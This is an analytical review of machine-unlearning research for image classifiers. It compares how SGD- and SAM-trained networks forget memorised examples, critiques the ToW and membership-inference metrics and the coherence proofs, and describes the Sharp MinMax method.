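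### Forget sets sorted by memorisation

Zhao and colleagues used SGD to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. For each data set they built low-, medium- and high-memorisation forget sets of 3,000 images, chosen in the same way as Tang and Khanna's. They tuned every unlearning method for the best ToW on each set and averaged three runs, or six for SalUn and random labelling, whose results varied more. The table gives ToW as a percentage:

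| Method | CIFAR-100 low | CIFAR-100 medium | CIFAR-100 high | CIFAR-10 low | CIFAR-10 medium | CIFAR-10 high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 98.3 | 51.6 | 2.6 | 98.8 | 72.3 | 23.1 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 97.4 | 83.0 | 76.8 | 93.3 | 88.4 | 76.0 |
| L1-Sparse | 85.7 | 82.8 | 75.4 | 91.4 | 81.6 | 62.9 |
| NegGrad | 98.6 | 91.7 | 88.9 | 96.5 | 83.1 | 66.1 |
| SCRUB | 98.2 | 76.1 | 59.4 | 98.8 | 92.3 | 78.0 |
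| SalUn | 96.4 | 56.4 | 53.8 | 77.4 | 75.8 | 88.6 |
| Random labelling | 77.0 | 54.8 | 40.9 | 70.9 | 54.8 | 87.7 |

The top row follows almost directly from the definition of memorisation. The original CIFAR-100 model classified nearly every image in both the low and high sets correctly. The retrained model classified 99.9% of the low set correctly but only 2.6% of the high set, so an unlearning method had to reverse nearly every prediction on the high set.

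Tang and Khanna's later scores for NegGrad with SGD come in the same order on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with the high set lowest.

SalUn and random labelling reverse the order on CIFAR-10, doing better on highly memorised examples than on less memorised ones. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to how sharply both methods lower accuracy on the forget set. SalUn forgot too much on the low-memorisation set, where its accuracy fell to 81.3% while the retrained model scored 99.7%. On the high-memorisation set, the large drop left it at 32.3%, fairly close to the retrained model's 23.4%. The reversal did not occur on CIFAR-100.

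Overlap between the forget and retain sets does not explain why the high set was hardest to unlearn. The high set had the lowest entanglement score of the three on both datasets, which should have made it easier to unlearn. On CIFAR-100, the scores were about 20,500 for the high set, 30,000 for the low set and 58,700 for the medium set.

### Further to go, or slower to move

A low ToW on the high set could mean that memorised examples are harder to unlearn, or only that their predictions must change more to match the retrained model's. Retraining lowered CIFAR-100 forget accuracy by 47 points on the medium set and 97 points on the high set. As a rough check, the next table uses the published accuracies to give the share of that drop that each method achieved.

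| Method | Medium: forget accuracy | Medium: share of drop | High: forget accuracy | High: share of drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 60.2% | 84% | 12.3% | 90% |
| L1-Sparse | 56.6% | 92% | 15.2% | 87% |
| NegGrad | 54.3% | 97% | 5.6% | 97% |
| SCRUB | 74.5% | 54% | 40.9% | 61% |
| SalUn | 79.9% | 42% | 33.6% | 68% |
| Random labelling | 68.0% | 67% | 39.8% | 62% |

Most methods covered at least as large a share of the distance to the target on the high-memorisation set, so the memorised images do not look especially resistant to removal. They started much further from the target, so covering the same share of the distance left a larger gap.

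The effect on the rest of the model is less clear. NegGrad lowered test accuracy from 75.0% to 69.4% when it removed the medium set and to 67.8% when it removed the high set. Per point of forgetting, test accuracy fell by 0.12 points for the medium set and 0.08 for the high set. But retain accuracy fell by 0.4 points for the medium set and 2.8 for the high set, so the drop per point of forgetting was about three times as large for the high set. These comparisons are rough because the medium-set forget accuracy has a 95% confidence interval of ±14.5 points and the settings differed between forget sets.

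Zhao and colleagues describe the results in both ways. In the main text, they call memorised examples harder to unlearn because ToW falls. In an appendix caption, they interpret the larger drop in forget accuracy as a sign that unlearning was more effective on those examples.

A higher ToW does not always mean closer agreement with the retrained model on individual images either. On the high CIFAR-10 set, NegGrad raised ToW from 23.1 to 66.1, but its predictions differed from the retrained model's on 12.2% of images, compared with 7.3% for the original model.

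### Treating memorised examples separately

If some examples need a lot of unlearning and others need none, it makes sense to treat them separately. Zhao and colleagues built a forget set from 1,000 low-, 1,000 medium- and 1,000 high-memorisation images and unlearned the three groups in turn. On CIFAR-100 this raised NegGrad's ToW score from 86.1 to 92.1. Splitting the same images into random thirds lowered it to 61.3, so the gain came from sorting by memorisation. The best CIFAR-10 recipe left the low group alone, fine-tuned on the retain set for the medium group and used SalUn for the high group. It scored 96.5, compared with 84.9 for the best of the four methods applied to all the images at once.

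Estimating memorisation scores takes far longer than retraining, so an unlearning method that relied on them would be slower than retraining. Zhao and Triantafillou (2024), in *Scalability of memorization-based machine unlearning*, therefore tested faster substitutes. One is the model's probability for the correct label, averaged over training. A memorised image tends to have a low average because the model learns it late. On CIFAR-100, this average had a rank correlation of −0.91 with the memorisation score and took about 8% as long to compute as retraining. Sorting examples by such measures also improved unlearning. The two papers share authors, so the second extends the first result more than it independently checks it.

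In *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning*, Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues use an example's individual privacy loss to estimate how hard it is to unlearn by fine-tuning. This loss limits how different the model could be from one retrained without that example, so this measure too treats difficulty as distance from the retrained model. According to *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026), a 2024 study by Rizwan and colleagues linked persistent examples to four factors, including closeness to the decision boundary, where the model switches from one label to another.

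Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning*, built a method around that boundary. They argue that because models memorise some examples more strongly than others, treating all of them alike over-forgets some and leaves traces of others. Their method divides the forget set by the original model's confidence:

- For a confident prediction, the target is a mixture of the original output and a uniform guess. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 98% among ten classes and the original output has a weight of 0.6, the target for "cat" is 0.6 × 98% + 0.4 × 10%, or about 63%. The label stays the same.
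- An unconfident prediction lies near the boundary, and Li and colleagues expect the model to get it wrong after ideal unlearning. The target is the typical output for the most similar other class.

After a random tenth of the training data was removed from a ResNet-18, forget accuracy was within 0.17 points of test accuracy, which was 82.1%. This supports the method for random forget sets, but it does not test whether memorised examples are harder to remove. Confidence at the end of training is a poor guide to memorisation. A network that has fully memorised a cat image labelled "chair" may be very confident in that label, and the first rule would then preserve the label that unlearning should remove. The second rule gives every boundary example a wrong label, even when a retrained model would classify it correctly.

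### Coherence and leaving a minimum

Chang and Khanna approach the question from the shape of the loss. The second derivatives of an example's loss form a matrix called the Hessian, which records how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Near a minimum, the gradient is approximately the Hessian times the displacement from the minimum. If w is that displacement, a NegGrad step is

w ← w − ηα H_R w + η(1 − α) H_F w

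where H_R and H_F are the average Hessians of the retain and forget examples in the batch. (α is still the retain weight. Chang and Khanna use the letter for the forget weight.) The retain term pulls the weights back to the minimum and the forget term pushes them away. In this theory unlearning succeeds if the average squared distance from the minimum grows without limit.

Whether it does depends partly on coherence, which measures how far the examples' curvature directions align. For two examples i and j, the alignment is the size of the product of the square roots of their Hessians:

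S_ij = ‖H_i^½ H_j^½‖

Coherence is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix S, divided by the largest curvature of the loss on any single example. Suppose the loss on each of n examples curves in only one direction, and equally sharply. Coherence is then n if the directions are identical and 1 if they are all at right angles to each other.

For unlearning, Chang and Khanna pair every retain example with every forget example, take a weighted average of the two Hessians in each pair, and measure the coherence of the pairs. With 25 examples in each set and equal weights, the simple case above gives a coherence of 625 when all directions are identical and about 49 when they are all at right angles to each other.

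Their Theorem 3.6 states that the weights leave the minimum if

λ ≥ √2 c / (η [α n_F √(n_R/B − 1) + (1 − α) n_R √(n_F/B − 1)])

Here c is the coherence, λ is the largest curvature of the average over all pairs, B is the batch size, and n_R and n_F are the numbers of retain and forget examples. With 25 examples in each set, a batch size of 5, a step size of 0.1 and an α of 0.5, λ must be at least 177 when c is 625, but only 14 when c is 49. For a given λ, lower coherence therefore makes the minimum easier to leave.

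Memorised noise should lower coherence. In the signal-and-noise model, an example's curvature points along a mixture of its signal and its noise. If the signal dominates, all the examples share a direction, and the retain set makes it harder to forget any one of them. If the noise dominates, their directions are nearly at right angles to each other.

### Gaps in the proof

The comparison above holds λ fixed, but λ also depends on alignment. If each example has curvature h, the largest curvature of the average over pairs is h when the directions are identical and h/50 when they are at right angles. The theorem therefore requires h to be at least 177 for identical directions and at least about 700 for directions at right angles, which is the opposite of the intended conclusion.

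A simpler argument supports Chang and Khanna better. If the loss on a forget example curves in a direction that no other example shares, an average step multiplies the displacement in that direction by 1 + η(1 − α)h/n_F, which is above 1. The displacement therefore keeps growing, with no retain gradient to oppose it. If the retain examples share the direction equally and α is above 0.5, their gradients outweigh the forget gradient on average and pull the weights back.

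Theorem 3.9 is meant to connect coherence to the strength of the signal. It divides an upper bound on the largest eigenvalue of S by an upper bound on the largest curvature of a pair. But the ratio of two upper bounds does not bound the ratio of the quantities. If one quantity is at most 10 and the other at most 5, the ratio of the bounds is 2, but the quantities could be 10 and 1, with a ratio of 10, or 1 and 5, with a ratio of 0.2.

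The two limits that Chang and Khanna compare also differ by at most a factor of two, and only because their proof omits a term for the combined noise of the retain and forget examples. They drop this term on the grounds that it vanishes as the images grow, but it does not, and restoring it with the correct factor makes the limits equal. The proof also bounds the overlap between noise vectors by the product of their lengths, as if they were parallel, even though they are nearly at right angles. The link between memorisation and low coherence is plausible, but the theorem does not establish it.

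Chang and Khanna also offer a converse, Theorem 3.7, to show that their threshold is nearly the best possible. It relies on an example in which every forget Hessian is zero, so the forget set has no effect and the example describes ordinary training on the retain set.

### Experiments with added noise

In an artificial test with 50 examples in each set, Chang and Khanna held the average curvature at 2 and varied the coherence and batch size. After 1,000 steps, the boundary between runs that stayed near the minimum and runs that left it was close to the one predicted by the stability condition, especially with batches of at least 10.

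They then trained small two-layer networks on 50 signal-and-noise examples and used NegGrad to remove half of them. They varied the signal strength and the number of entries in each patch (100 to 1,100). The networks had roughly 2,000 to 22,000 weights, far more than the number of training examples, so all were heavily overparameterised. Forget loss rose most in the networks that had fitted their training data but did badly on new data. But longer patches add noise as well as weights, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of overparameterisation from that of noise.

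The more realistic test used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Chang and Khanna added random noise of three different variances to the images, trained a network to 100% training accuracy at each level, and then ran NegGrad on a tenth of the training set with α at 0.7. These are the forget losses, with standard deviations:

| Step | Variance 0.1 | Variance 0.3 | Variance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 ± 0.001 | 0.002 ± 0.000 | 0.002 ± 0.000 |
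| 200 | 0.07 ± 0.08 | 0.16 ± 0.17 | 0.63 ± 0.56 |
| 300 | 0.39 ± 0.43 | 0.56 ± 0.56 | 1.49 ± 0.98 |
| 400 | 1.44 ± 1.56 | 2.39 ± 1.28 | 5.51 ± 1.87 |
| 450 | 2.50 ± 2.35 | 2.93 ± 1.29 | 5.58 ± 1.84 |

The networks started with nearly the same forget loss, so a difference in initial confidence is unlikely to explain the result. The loss rose sooner with the noisiest images, reaching about 2.5 after 350 steps instead of 450. The spread makes the two lower noise levels hard to tell apart.

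A faster rise in forget loss is not necessarily better unlearning. A loss of 5.5 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.4% for the correct label, whereas guessing uniformly among ten classes gives 10%, a loss of 2.3. Chang and Khanna don't report retain or test accuracy for these runs, so the noisiest network may simply have lost accuracy overall sooner. They also don't report the forget loss of a retrained model, and that loss would vary with the noise level because noisier images are harder to classify. Comparing forget loss at equal retain and test accuracy, with a retrained model for each noise level, would show whether the extra noise helped.

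### Two definitions of easy

The two papers agree that gradient ascent changes predictions most where the model has memorised. In Zhao and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments, NegGrad left forget accuracy at 99.6% on the low-memorisation set and 5.6% on the high-memorisation set. The memorised images were much easier to remove if success means moving away from the original model, but the low-memorisation set was easier if success means matching the retrained model, because the original model already matched it there.

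The papers also differ in that Zhao and colleagues compare examples within one model, while Chang and Khanna compare models trained on different data. A model trained on noisy images might be easier to change overall, even if its most memorised examples still needed the most change to unlearn.

An early measure of unlearning had the same ambiguity. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Learn to Forget*, introduced a method called Forsaken, which trains a small generator to adjust the network until its outputs on the forget set resemble its outputs on unseen data. They scored it by the forgetting rate:

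(AF − BF) / BT

Before unlearning, a membership attack classifies BT of the forget examples as training data and BF as unseen data. After unlearning, it classifies AF of them as unseen. Forsaken achieved an average rate above 90% on eight data sets, with an accuracy loss below 5%.

A forgetting rate of 100% is the right target only for memorised examples. Zhao and colleagues ran a simple membership attack on their retrained CIFAR-100 models. It classified all of the high-memorisation images as unseen, but only 1.6% of the low-memorisation images, because those look so much like the retain set. Retraining would therefore have a forgetting rate of about 100% on the high-memorisation images and under 2% on the low-memorisation ones, although it is correct in both cases. Memorised examples will nearly always seem easier to forget by this measure.

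### Models trained with SGD

Zhao and colleagues trained their original models with SGD, so their results apply directly to it. In such a model, the highly memorised examples take the most work to remove, and a developer can leave many of the others alone. If SGD memorised more examples than SAM, which is still disputed, a developer would have more to remove from an SGD-trained model.

Chang and Khanna's theory suggests that this extra work might go faster. In Tang and Khanna's CIFAR-100 results, the SGD-trained model forgot more of the high set than the SAM-trained one, which is consistent with the theory. On ImageNet, the two models hardly differed.

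Sharpness, as well as memorisation, could explain the CIFAR-100 difference. SGD tends to find sharper minima than SAM, and a larger λ makes the condition in Theorem 3.6 easier to meet even if coherence is unchanged. To test this, a researcher could train models with both optimisers on the same data, estimate memorisation scores for each, and compare how quickly NegGrad changes the predictions for examples with equal scores. Sharpness would be the more likely cause if the SGD-trained model still changed faster, while memorisation would be the better explanation if the difference disappeared.

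## Whether lower forget accuracy means better unlearning

SGD's lower forget accuracy is an advantage if the developer wants the model to forget images so thoroughly that it mislabels them. It may not be an advantage if the developer wants the model to behave as if it had never trained on those images, because such a model may well label them correctly.

### The retrained model or the lowest score

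Most researchers aim for the retrained model's forget accuracy. For a random forget set, this should be close to the same model's test accuracy. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, prove that

P(|test accuracy − forget accuracy| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2|F|ε²)

where |F| is the number of forget examples. With 3,000 images, the chance of a gap of three points or more is below 1%. In Tang and Khanna's CIFAR-10 experiment, which used a random forget set, the retrained model scored 92.6% on the forget set and 92.5% on the test set. Random labelling with SGD ended at 86.6% on the forget set, so it over-forgot by six points.

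When the forget set carries a harmful bias, Kurmanji and colleagues aim for the highest possible error instead. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, likewise says that maximal error suits biased or poisoned data, where the aim is not to imitate retraining. Retraining can leave a bias in place if the developer has found only some of the affected examples, because the model will learn it again from the rest.

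Even for this purpose, low forget accuracy is not enough, because a model that has overfitted to the forget set could misclassify every example in it and still apply the bias to new images.

When the forget set consists of wrong labels, aiming for high error on it is nearly the same as aiming to match the retrained model, because that model isn't trained on the wrong labels. Kurmanji and colleagues took five CIFAR-10 classes, swapped the labels of 50 images from each of two classes, and then used each method to forget those 100 images. The original ResNet confused the two classes on 92 test images on average, the retrained model on 18, and NegGrad on 69. SCRUB, which is designed to raise error on the forget set, confused them on 20, close to the retrained model.

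Kurmanji and colleagues also cite two objections to using retraining as the standard. Training on two data sets that share no examples can produce almost identical weights, so weights close to the retrained model's do not prove that an example's influence is gone. Retraining with different settings can also produce a different model, so a method may have worked even if its result doesn't match one particular retrained model. Both objections apply more to comparing weights than to comparing accuracy, which should vary less between retrained models.

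### How over-forgetting can expose a removed image

When data is removed for privacy, too much forgetting can be worse than none. Kurmanji and colleagues removed 100 images of one CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet, then trained an attack to distinguish the removed images from test images by their loss, a task where random guessing is right 50% of the time.

| Model | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 65.3% |
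| SCRUB | 78.0% |
| SCRUB with rewinding | 58.7% |
| Retrained | 54.0% |

In just one of four settings, SCRUB made the removed images easier to identify than they had been before unlearning. In the other three, where Kurmanji and colleagues removed a whole class or used a different network, the attack on SCRUB was right only 52% to 54% of the time. They expect the problem mainly when the forget set is a small part of a class. The model still recognises other images of that class, so a very high loss on a removed image stands out.

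Rewinding is their remedy, and it avoids retraining:

1. Collect unseen images with the same distribution as the forget set.
2. Run SCRUB to the end, saving the model after every pass.
3. Measure the final model's error on the unseen images.
4. Go back to the saved model whose error on the forget set is closest to that figure.

The unseen images show how often the model errs on such pictures when it has neither trained on them nor tried to forget them.

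This would be hard to apply to Tang and Khanna's main experiments. Feldman and Zhang's memorisation scores cover training images, so unseen images with matching scores are not readily available. Using ordinary test images would set the target at about 75%, which is far from correct for the high- and low-memorisation sets.

### The target for each forget set

Tang and Khanna's ToW scores compare an unlearned model with a retrained one, so one can calculate the retrained model's forget accuracy, which is the target, from the scores. The table compares this target with the forget accuracy of NegGrad when it starts from the SGD-trained models. The ImageNet targets for the high and medium sets are rounded.

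| Forget set | Retrained | NegGrad with SGD | NegGrad with ASAM, radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, high | 3.3% | 12.9% | 15.4% |
| CIFAR-100, medium | 57.5% | 60.3% | 69.5% |
| CIFAR-100, low | 100.0% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| ImageNet, high | 14% | 25.1% | 28.4% |
| ImageNet, medium | 52% | 56.9% | 62.0% |
| ImageNet, low | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% |

On the high and medium sets, SGD and SAM both left forget accuracy too high, but SGD came closer to the target. The difference was largest on the medium CIFAR-100 set, where SGD was less than three points too high and standard SAM, at 80.1%, was almost 23 points too high. If the original model labelled nearly all these images correctly, SAM achieved less than half of the necessary drop.

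On the low sets, any noticeable drop is over-forgetting, and a higher forget accuracy is better. With the other four methods, ASAM did better than SGD on the low CIFAR-100 set:

| Method | SGD | ASAM, radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Random labelling | 89.2% | 90.5% |
| L1-Sparse | 91.4% | 94.5% |
| SalUn | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| SCRUB | 32.6% | 99.9% |

All of these methods except SCRUB also over-forget the medium set. With SGD, random labelling, SalUn and L1-Sparse ended with forget accuracy between 37% and 41%, at least 16 points below the retrained model. ASAM left all three slightly higher, and so closer to the retrained model. On this set, SGD's lower forget accuracy helps with NegGrad but hurts with these three methods.

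The target also matters for interpreting the reversal on Tiny-ImageNet, where NegGrad left a SAM-trained model with a forget accuracy of 99.2% under SGD and 62.8% under ASAM. The target is the retrained model's 59.4%, so ASAM came close, while SGD had hardly begun to unlearn the forget set.

A model can reach the right forget accuracy because it has become less accurate overall, rather than because it has unlearned the forget set. On the medium CIFAR-100 set, NegGrad with SGD had a forget accuracy of 60.3%, close to the retrained model's. But its test accuracy was 66.2%, compared with 74.1% for the retrained model, and its retain accuracy was almost seven points lower. SGD may therefore have removed less of the memorised information than one would infer from its forget accuracy.

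Over-forgetting on the low set does not necessarily expose the removed images either. NegGrad with SGD mislabelled 67 of the 3,000 images, while the retrained model labelled essentially all of them correctly. But NegGrad also mislabelled almost 9% of the retain set, so a mistake alone would not show that someone had asked for an image's removal. An attacker would have to compare the image with others that were just as easy to classify.

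### A score that rewards over-forgetting

In Tang and Khanna's version of ToW, a model's score keeps rising as its forget accuracy falls below the target. A model that matched the retrained one on the retain and test sets but mislabelled every image in the medium CIFAR-100 forget set would score 157.5, whereas a perfect match on all three sets scores 100. Zhao and colleagues' version, which uses absolute differences, would give the model that mislabelled every image 42.5.

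Some published scores exceed 100. In the vision transformer experiment, Sharp MinMax, which deliberately overfits part of the network to the forget set, scored 103.4 and 105.9 on the low set when combined with ASAM. Either over-forgetting or better test accuracy than the retrained model's could explain this, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

The last column gives ToW for the medium CIFAR-100 set, recalculated from the separate accuracies with absolute differences. Tang and Khanna did not publish these figures. All the models started from SGD training, and ASAM has a radius of 1.0.

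| Method and unlearning optimiser | Forget accuracy | Published ToW | Absolute ToW |
|---|---|---|---|
| NegGrad, SGD | 60.3% | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| NegGrad, ASAM | 69.5% | 81.5 | 81.5 |
| Random labelling, SGD | 37.1% | 84.4 | 55.8 |
| Random labelling, ASAM | 38.7% | 86.8 | 59.3 |
| SalUn, SGD | 40.7% | 83.1 | 59.2 |
| SalUn, ASAM | 48.2% | 92.2 | 76.5 |
| L1-Sparse, SGD | 36.8% | 68.7 | 45.1 |
| L1-Sparse, ASAM | 41.5% | 75.6 | 54.7 |
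| SCRUB, SGD | 81.4% | 76.1 | 75.9 |
| SCRUB, ASAM | 85.1% | 73.4 | 71.4 |
| Sharp MinMax, SGD | 66.0% | 76.7 | 76.7 |
| Sharp MinMax, ASAM | 46.9% | 94.9 | 76.7 |

NegGrad with SGD moves from the middle of the table to the top. Random labelling with SGD had a slightly higher published score than NegGrad with SGD, but its score falls by almost 29 points because its forget accuracy was 20 points too low. Sharp MinMax with ASAM loses its 18-point lead over Sharp MinMax with SGD.

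The correction doesn't always favour SGD. It widens ASAM's advantage with SalUn from 9 points to 17, and also widens it with L1-Sparse, because SGD had over-forgotten more. Sharp MinMax with standard SAM keeps its published score of 91.0, which is higher than any score in the last column, because its forget accuracy of 60.9% was just above the target.

The most misleading score is 99.4, for Sharp MinMax with ASAM on a model trained with small-radius ASAM. It looks like an almost perfect match with retraining, but retain accuracy was 5.9 points below the retrained model's, test accuracy 7.6 points below, and forget accuracy 14.4 points below. The score rewards over-forgetting, and that reward almost exactly cancelled the losses in retain and test accuracy. With absolute differences, the score would be 74.4.

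On this set, absolute differences do penalize SCRUB with ASAM by two points for beating the retrained model's test accuracy, which Tang and Khanna wanted to avoid. A simple compromise would be to keep the sign of the difference for retain and test accuracy and use the absolute difference for forget accuracy. SCRUB with ASAM would then regain its two points, SCRUB with SGD would gain slightly, and the other recalculated scores would stay the same.

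No published run on the high CIFAR-100 set could get credit for over-forgetting, because every run had a forget accuracy above the retrained model's 3.3%.

### What the membership scores measure

Tang and Khanna also report a membership inference attack as evidence that SAM improves privacy. They trained a classifier to distinguish retain images from test images using the model's outputs, then applied it to the forget set. They treat a lower score as better, and SAM scores lower almost everywhere.

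For random labelling, SalUn, SCRUB and L1-Sparse, however, the membership scores contain almost no information beyond forget accuracy, because 95 of the 96 scores equal 100 minus forget accuracy, to within one image. For example, SalUn with SGD on the high set had a forget accuracy of 16.567% and a membership score of 83.433%. An attack that assumed an image was in the training data whenever the model labelled it correctly would produce exactly these numbers. The one exception, for SCRUB, equals the forget accuracy itself and may be a copying error.

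The scores therefore appear to give the share of forget images that the attack classified as unseen. If so, a lower score means that more of the forget images still look like training data, which is the opposite of what a developer wants when removing memorised images. SCRUB with ASAM, starting from a SAM-trained model, has the best average in the table, at 5.7%. Its forget accuracies were 85.6%, 97.7% and 99.8%, so it had forgotten very little, and a model that had unlearned nothing would score even better.

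By the same calculation, a retrained model would score about 97% on the high set, 42.5% on the medium set and 0% on the low set. These figures are better targets than the lowest possible score. Zhao and colleagues' attack on their own retrained models gave similar results on the high and low sets.

The NegGrad scores differ from 100 minus forget accuracy by up to nine points, so they may come from other runs or contain some extra information. From the SGD-trained model, they were:

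| Forget set | Retrained (estimated) | SGD | ASAM, radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 96.7% | 86.9% | 84.5% |
| Medium | 42.5% | 37.2% | 30.1% |
| Low | 0.0% | 2.2% | 0.7% |

SGD is closer to retraining on the high and medium sets, and ASAM is closer on the low set. The table therefore does not show that SAM gives better privacy overall. An attack like the one Kurmanji and colleagues use, which learns to distinguish forget images from test images, would be a more useful test because it could detect both too little and too much forgetting.

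### Comparing whole distributions of outputs

Two models can have the same forget accuracy but classify different images correctly. KLoM (KL divergence of margins), which Kristian Georgiev and colleagues proposed in *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024), checks for this by comparing models one image at a time.

The margin measures how strongly a model prefers the correct label to the others. To calculate KLoM, a researcher retrains many models with different random seeds, unlearns many others, and records every model's margin on the same image. The researcher sorts the margins into bins and measures how far the two distributions differ with the KL divergence:

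Σ p_b log(p_b / q_b)

Here p_b and q_b are the shares of the two groups of models in bin b. Suppose there are two bins, for positive and negative margins. If 6 of 10 retrained models and 9 of 10 unlearned models have a positive margin, the distance is 0.6 × log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. Identical distributions have a distance of zero. KLoM rises when a model is too confident or not confident enough, so over-forgetting raises it.

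Tang and Khanna averaged the distances over the images in each set. These are the results for NegGrad from SGD-trained models on CIFAR-100, where lower is better:

| Set removed | Unlearning optimiser | Forget | Retain | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | SGD | 0.129 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| | SAM | 0.138 | 0.041 | 0.108 |
| Medium | SGD | 0.122 | 0.067 | 0.126 |
| | SAM | 0.159 | 0.033 | 0.098 |
| Low | SGD | 0.028 | 0.075 | 0.127 |
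| | SAM | 0.016 | 0.041 | 0.109 |

SGD is closer than SAM to the retrained models on the high and medium forget sets, as the accuracies suggested. Its advantage on the medium set is therefore not just a result of errors cancelling out in the average, but it is much smaller than the accuracies imply. SGD's forget accuracy was 3 points from the target and SAM's was 23, yet SGD's distance from the retrained models is about three quarters of SAM's. SGD must still have been too confident about some images and not confident enough about others.

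SAM is closer to the retrained models everywhere else, and the retain and test figures make up two thirds of the overall average. Whether SAM unlearned better depends on how much a developer cares about the removed images compared with the rest. Tang and Khanna also report that SAM was closer in every setting at the 95th percentile, which reflects the worst-matched images. SGD may therefore match the retrained models better on a typical memorised image but make larger errors on a few.

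Tang and Khanna used ten models and ten bins, whereas Mavrothalassitis and colleagues used 100 unlearned and 100 retrained models. With ten models, many bins will be empty or contain a single model, so the distance for any one image is a rough estimate, and the difference of 0.009 on the high set may not mean much.

It would also help to know how far the original model was from the retrained ones before unlearning, which Mavrothalassitis and colleagues recommend measuring first. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they found that original and retrained models gave almost the same outputs, even when retraining left out a tenth of the data. Any method that changed the model very little would therefore seem to succeed. The low-memorisation set has the same weakness, so SAM's small distance there could mean only that it changed the model very little.

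### Whether ascent moves towards the retrained model

Tang and Khanna acknowledge that NegGrad's objective encourages mistakes on the forget images, whereas a retrained model would treat them as unseen. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues argue that ascent can move a model away from the retrained one from the first step.

They prove this for a simple linear classifier trained with the loss e^(−w) on each example and a penalty of (λ/2)w² on the weight. The result is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose there are 900 retain examples and 100 forget examples. One feature appears in 90 of the retain examples and 9 of the forget examples, always pointing to the correct label. With λ at 0.01, their formulas give these weights for that feature:

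| Model | Weight |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.74 |
| Retrained | 1.75 |
| Equal ascent and descent | 0.57 |

Removing the forget set should barely change the feature's weight, because the feature is slightly more common in the retain set. But gradient ascent lowers the weight, because the model also relies on the feature for the forget examples. Stopping early would limit the damage, but the model would never be closer to the retrained one than it was at the start.

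This example gives the average retain and forget losses equal weight. With Tang and Khanna's retain weight of 0.99, the same calculation gives 1.73. The model still moves in the wrong direction, but only negligibly. The proof therefore gives more reason to avoid balanced ascent and descent than to avoid NegGrad as they ran it.

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also tested ascent on ResNet-9 models trained on CIFAR-10, both alone and alternating with descent on the retain set. Most runs either left the model nearly unchanged or badly damaged it. When they removed ten random images, a few ascent runs came close to retraining, but only with the right step size and stopping point. A researcher who picks the best of many settings by comparing them with retrained models could make ascent look reliable when it isn't. On one forget set with 0.2% of the data, alternating ascent and descent worked without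 breaking the model but took about a quarter as much computation as retraining.

Tang and Khanna ran NegGrad for ten passes on every forget set, although the correct forget accuracies ranged from 3.3% to 100%. SGD's close match on the medium set may be partly due to that choice. NegGrad has no rule for stopping at 57.5%, and a longer run could have lowered the accuracy further.

Training on the retain set afterwards does not always repair the damage. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues built a small data set with a cluster of four identical positive examples, then removed two of them. In the retrained model, the remaining two still help determine the boundary between the classes. With equal ascent and descent, the gradients from the removed examples cancel those from the remaining two, so the cluster has no effect on training and the model reaches a different boundary that misclassifies the remaining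 two. This boundary is a local minimum, so the model can stay there even after further training on the retain set.

Tang and Khanna's settings make such cancellation less likely. On CIFAR-100, a retain weight of 0.99 gives each forget image about 14% of the total influence of an identical retain image, so it would take about seven copies in the forget set to cancel one in the retain set. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues note that one can construct a similar failure for any weighting by changing the number of copies. Photographs with many near-duplicates are the most likely to be affected, and a retrained model would usually keep the original prediction for them.

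## Overfitting on purpose in one part of the network

Under NegGrad, the gradients that preserve the retain set and those that erase the forget set act on the same weights and can cancel each other out. Tang and Khanna's method, Sharp MinMax, gives each set its own weights. It trains most of the network on the retain set with SAM and uses the rest to overfit to the forget set. If overfitting makes removal more precise, Sharp MinMax should lower forget accuracy without the damage that SGD did under NegGrad.

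### The algorithm

Sharp MinMax first splits the network:

1. Run the forget set through the original model once, adding up the gradient of the loss for each weight.
2. Rank the weights by the absolute value of these sums.
3. Assign a fixed share of the weights to the forget part (30% for CIFAR-100, 5% for ImageNet) and the rest to the retain part.

The split stays fixed during unlearning. At each step, the retain optimiser takes a batch of retain examples, makes SAM's uphill move, computes the gradient at the shifted point and updates only the retain part. The forget optimiser then takes a batch of forget examples, with the sign of the loss reversed, and updates only the forget part.

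This confines the updates to one part of the network, but every image still passes through both parts, so a change to the forget part can alter the prediction for any image.

The split also changes what the retain weight α does. Under NegGrad, α sets the balance between the retain and forget gradients on each parameter. Here each parameter is updated using only one set, so α just scales the steps. With a step size of 0.02 and an α of 0.99, the effective step size is 0.0198 for the retain part and 0.0002 for the forget part. The forget part changes slowly, but no retain gradient counteracts its updates.

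### Which weights do the forgetting

Tang and Khanna give two incompatible rules for choosing the weights. In the main description and the pseudocode, they select the weights with the smallest gradients, but in the implementation notes they select those with the largest. They also call the chosen weights the "most salient" to the forget set, which fits choosing the largest gradients. Their published code should show which rule produced the results.

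Picking the weights with the smallest gradients might work, even though SalUn picks those with the largest. The algorithm adds up the gradients before taking the absolute value, so opposite gradients cancel. A weight with gradients of +5 and −5 on two images gets a total of 0, while a weight with +1 and +1 gets 2. The first weight ranks lower even though it matters more to each image. Choosing the smallest totals could therefore include some weights with large gradients on individual images.

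### Whether the forget part really becomes sharper

The method's name comes from maximising sharpness on the forget set, an idea that Tang and Khanna took from the sharp optimiser of Kim and colleagues. Let L be the forget loss with its sign reversed, and v the uphill move. SAM and sharpness maximisation then use these gradients:

SAM: ∇L(w + v)

Sharpness maximisation: 2∇L(w) − ∇L(w + v)

SAM adds the change in the gradient between w and w + v, and sharpness maximisation subtracts it.

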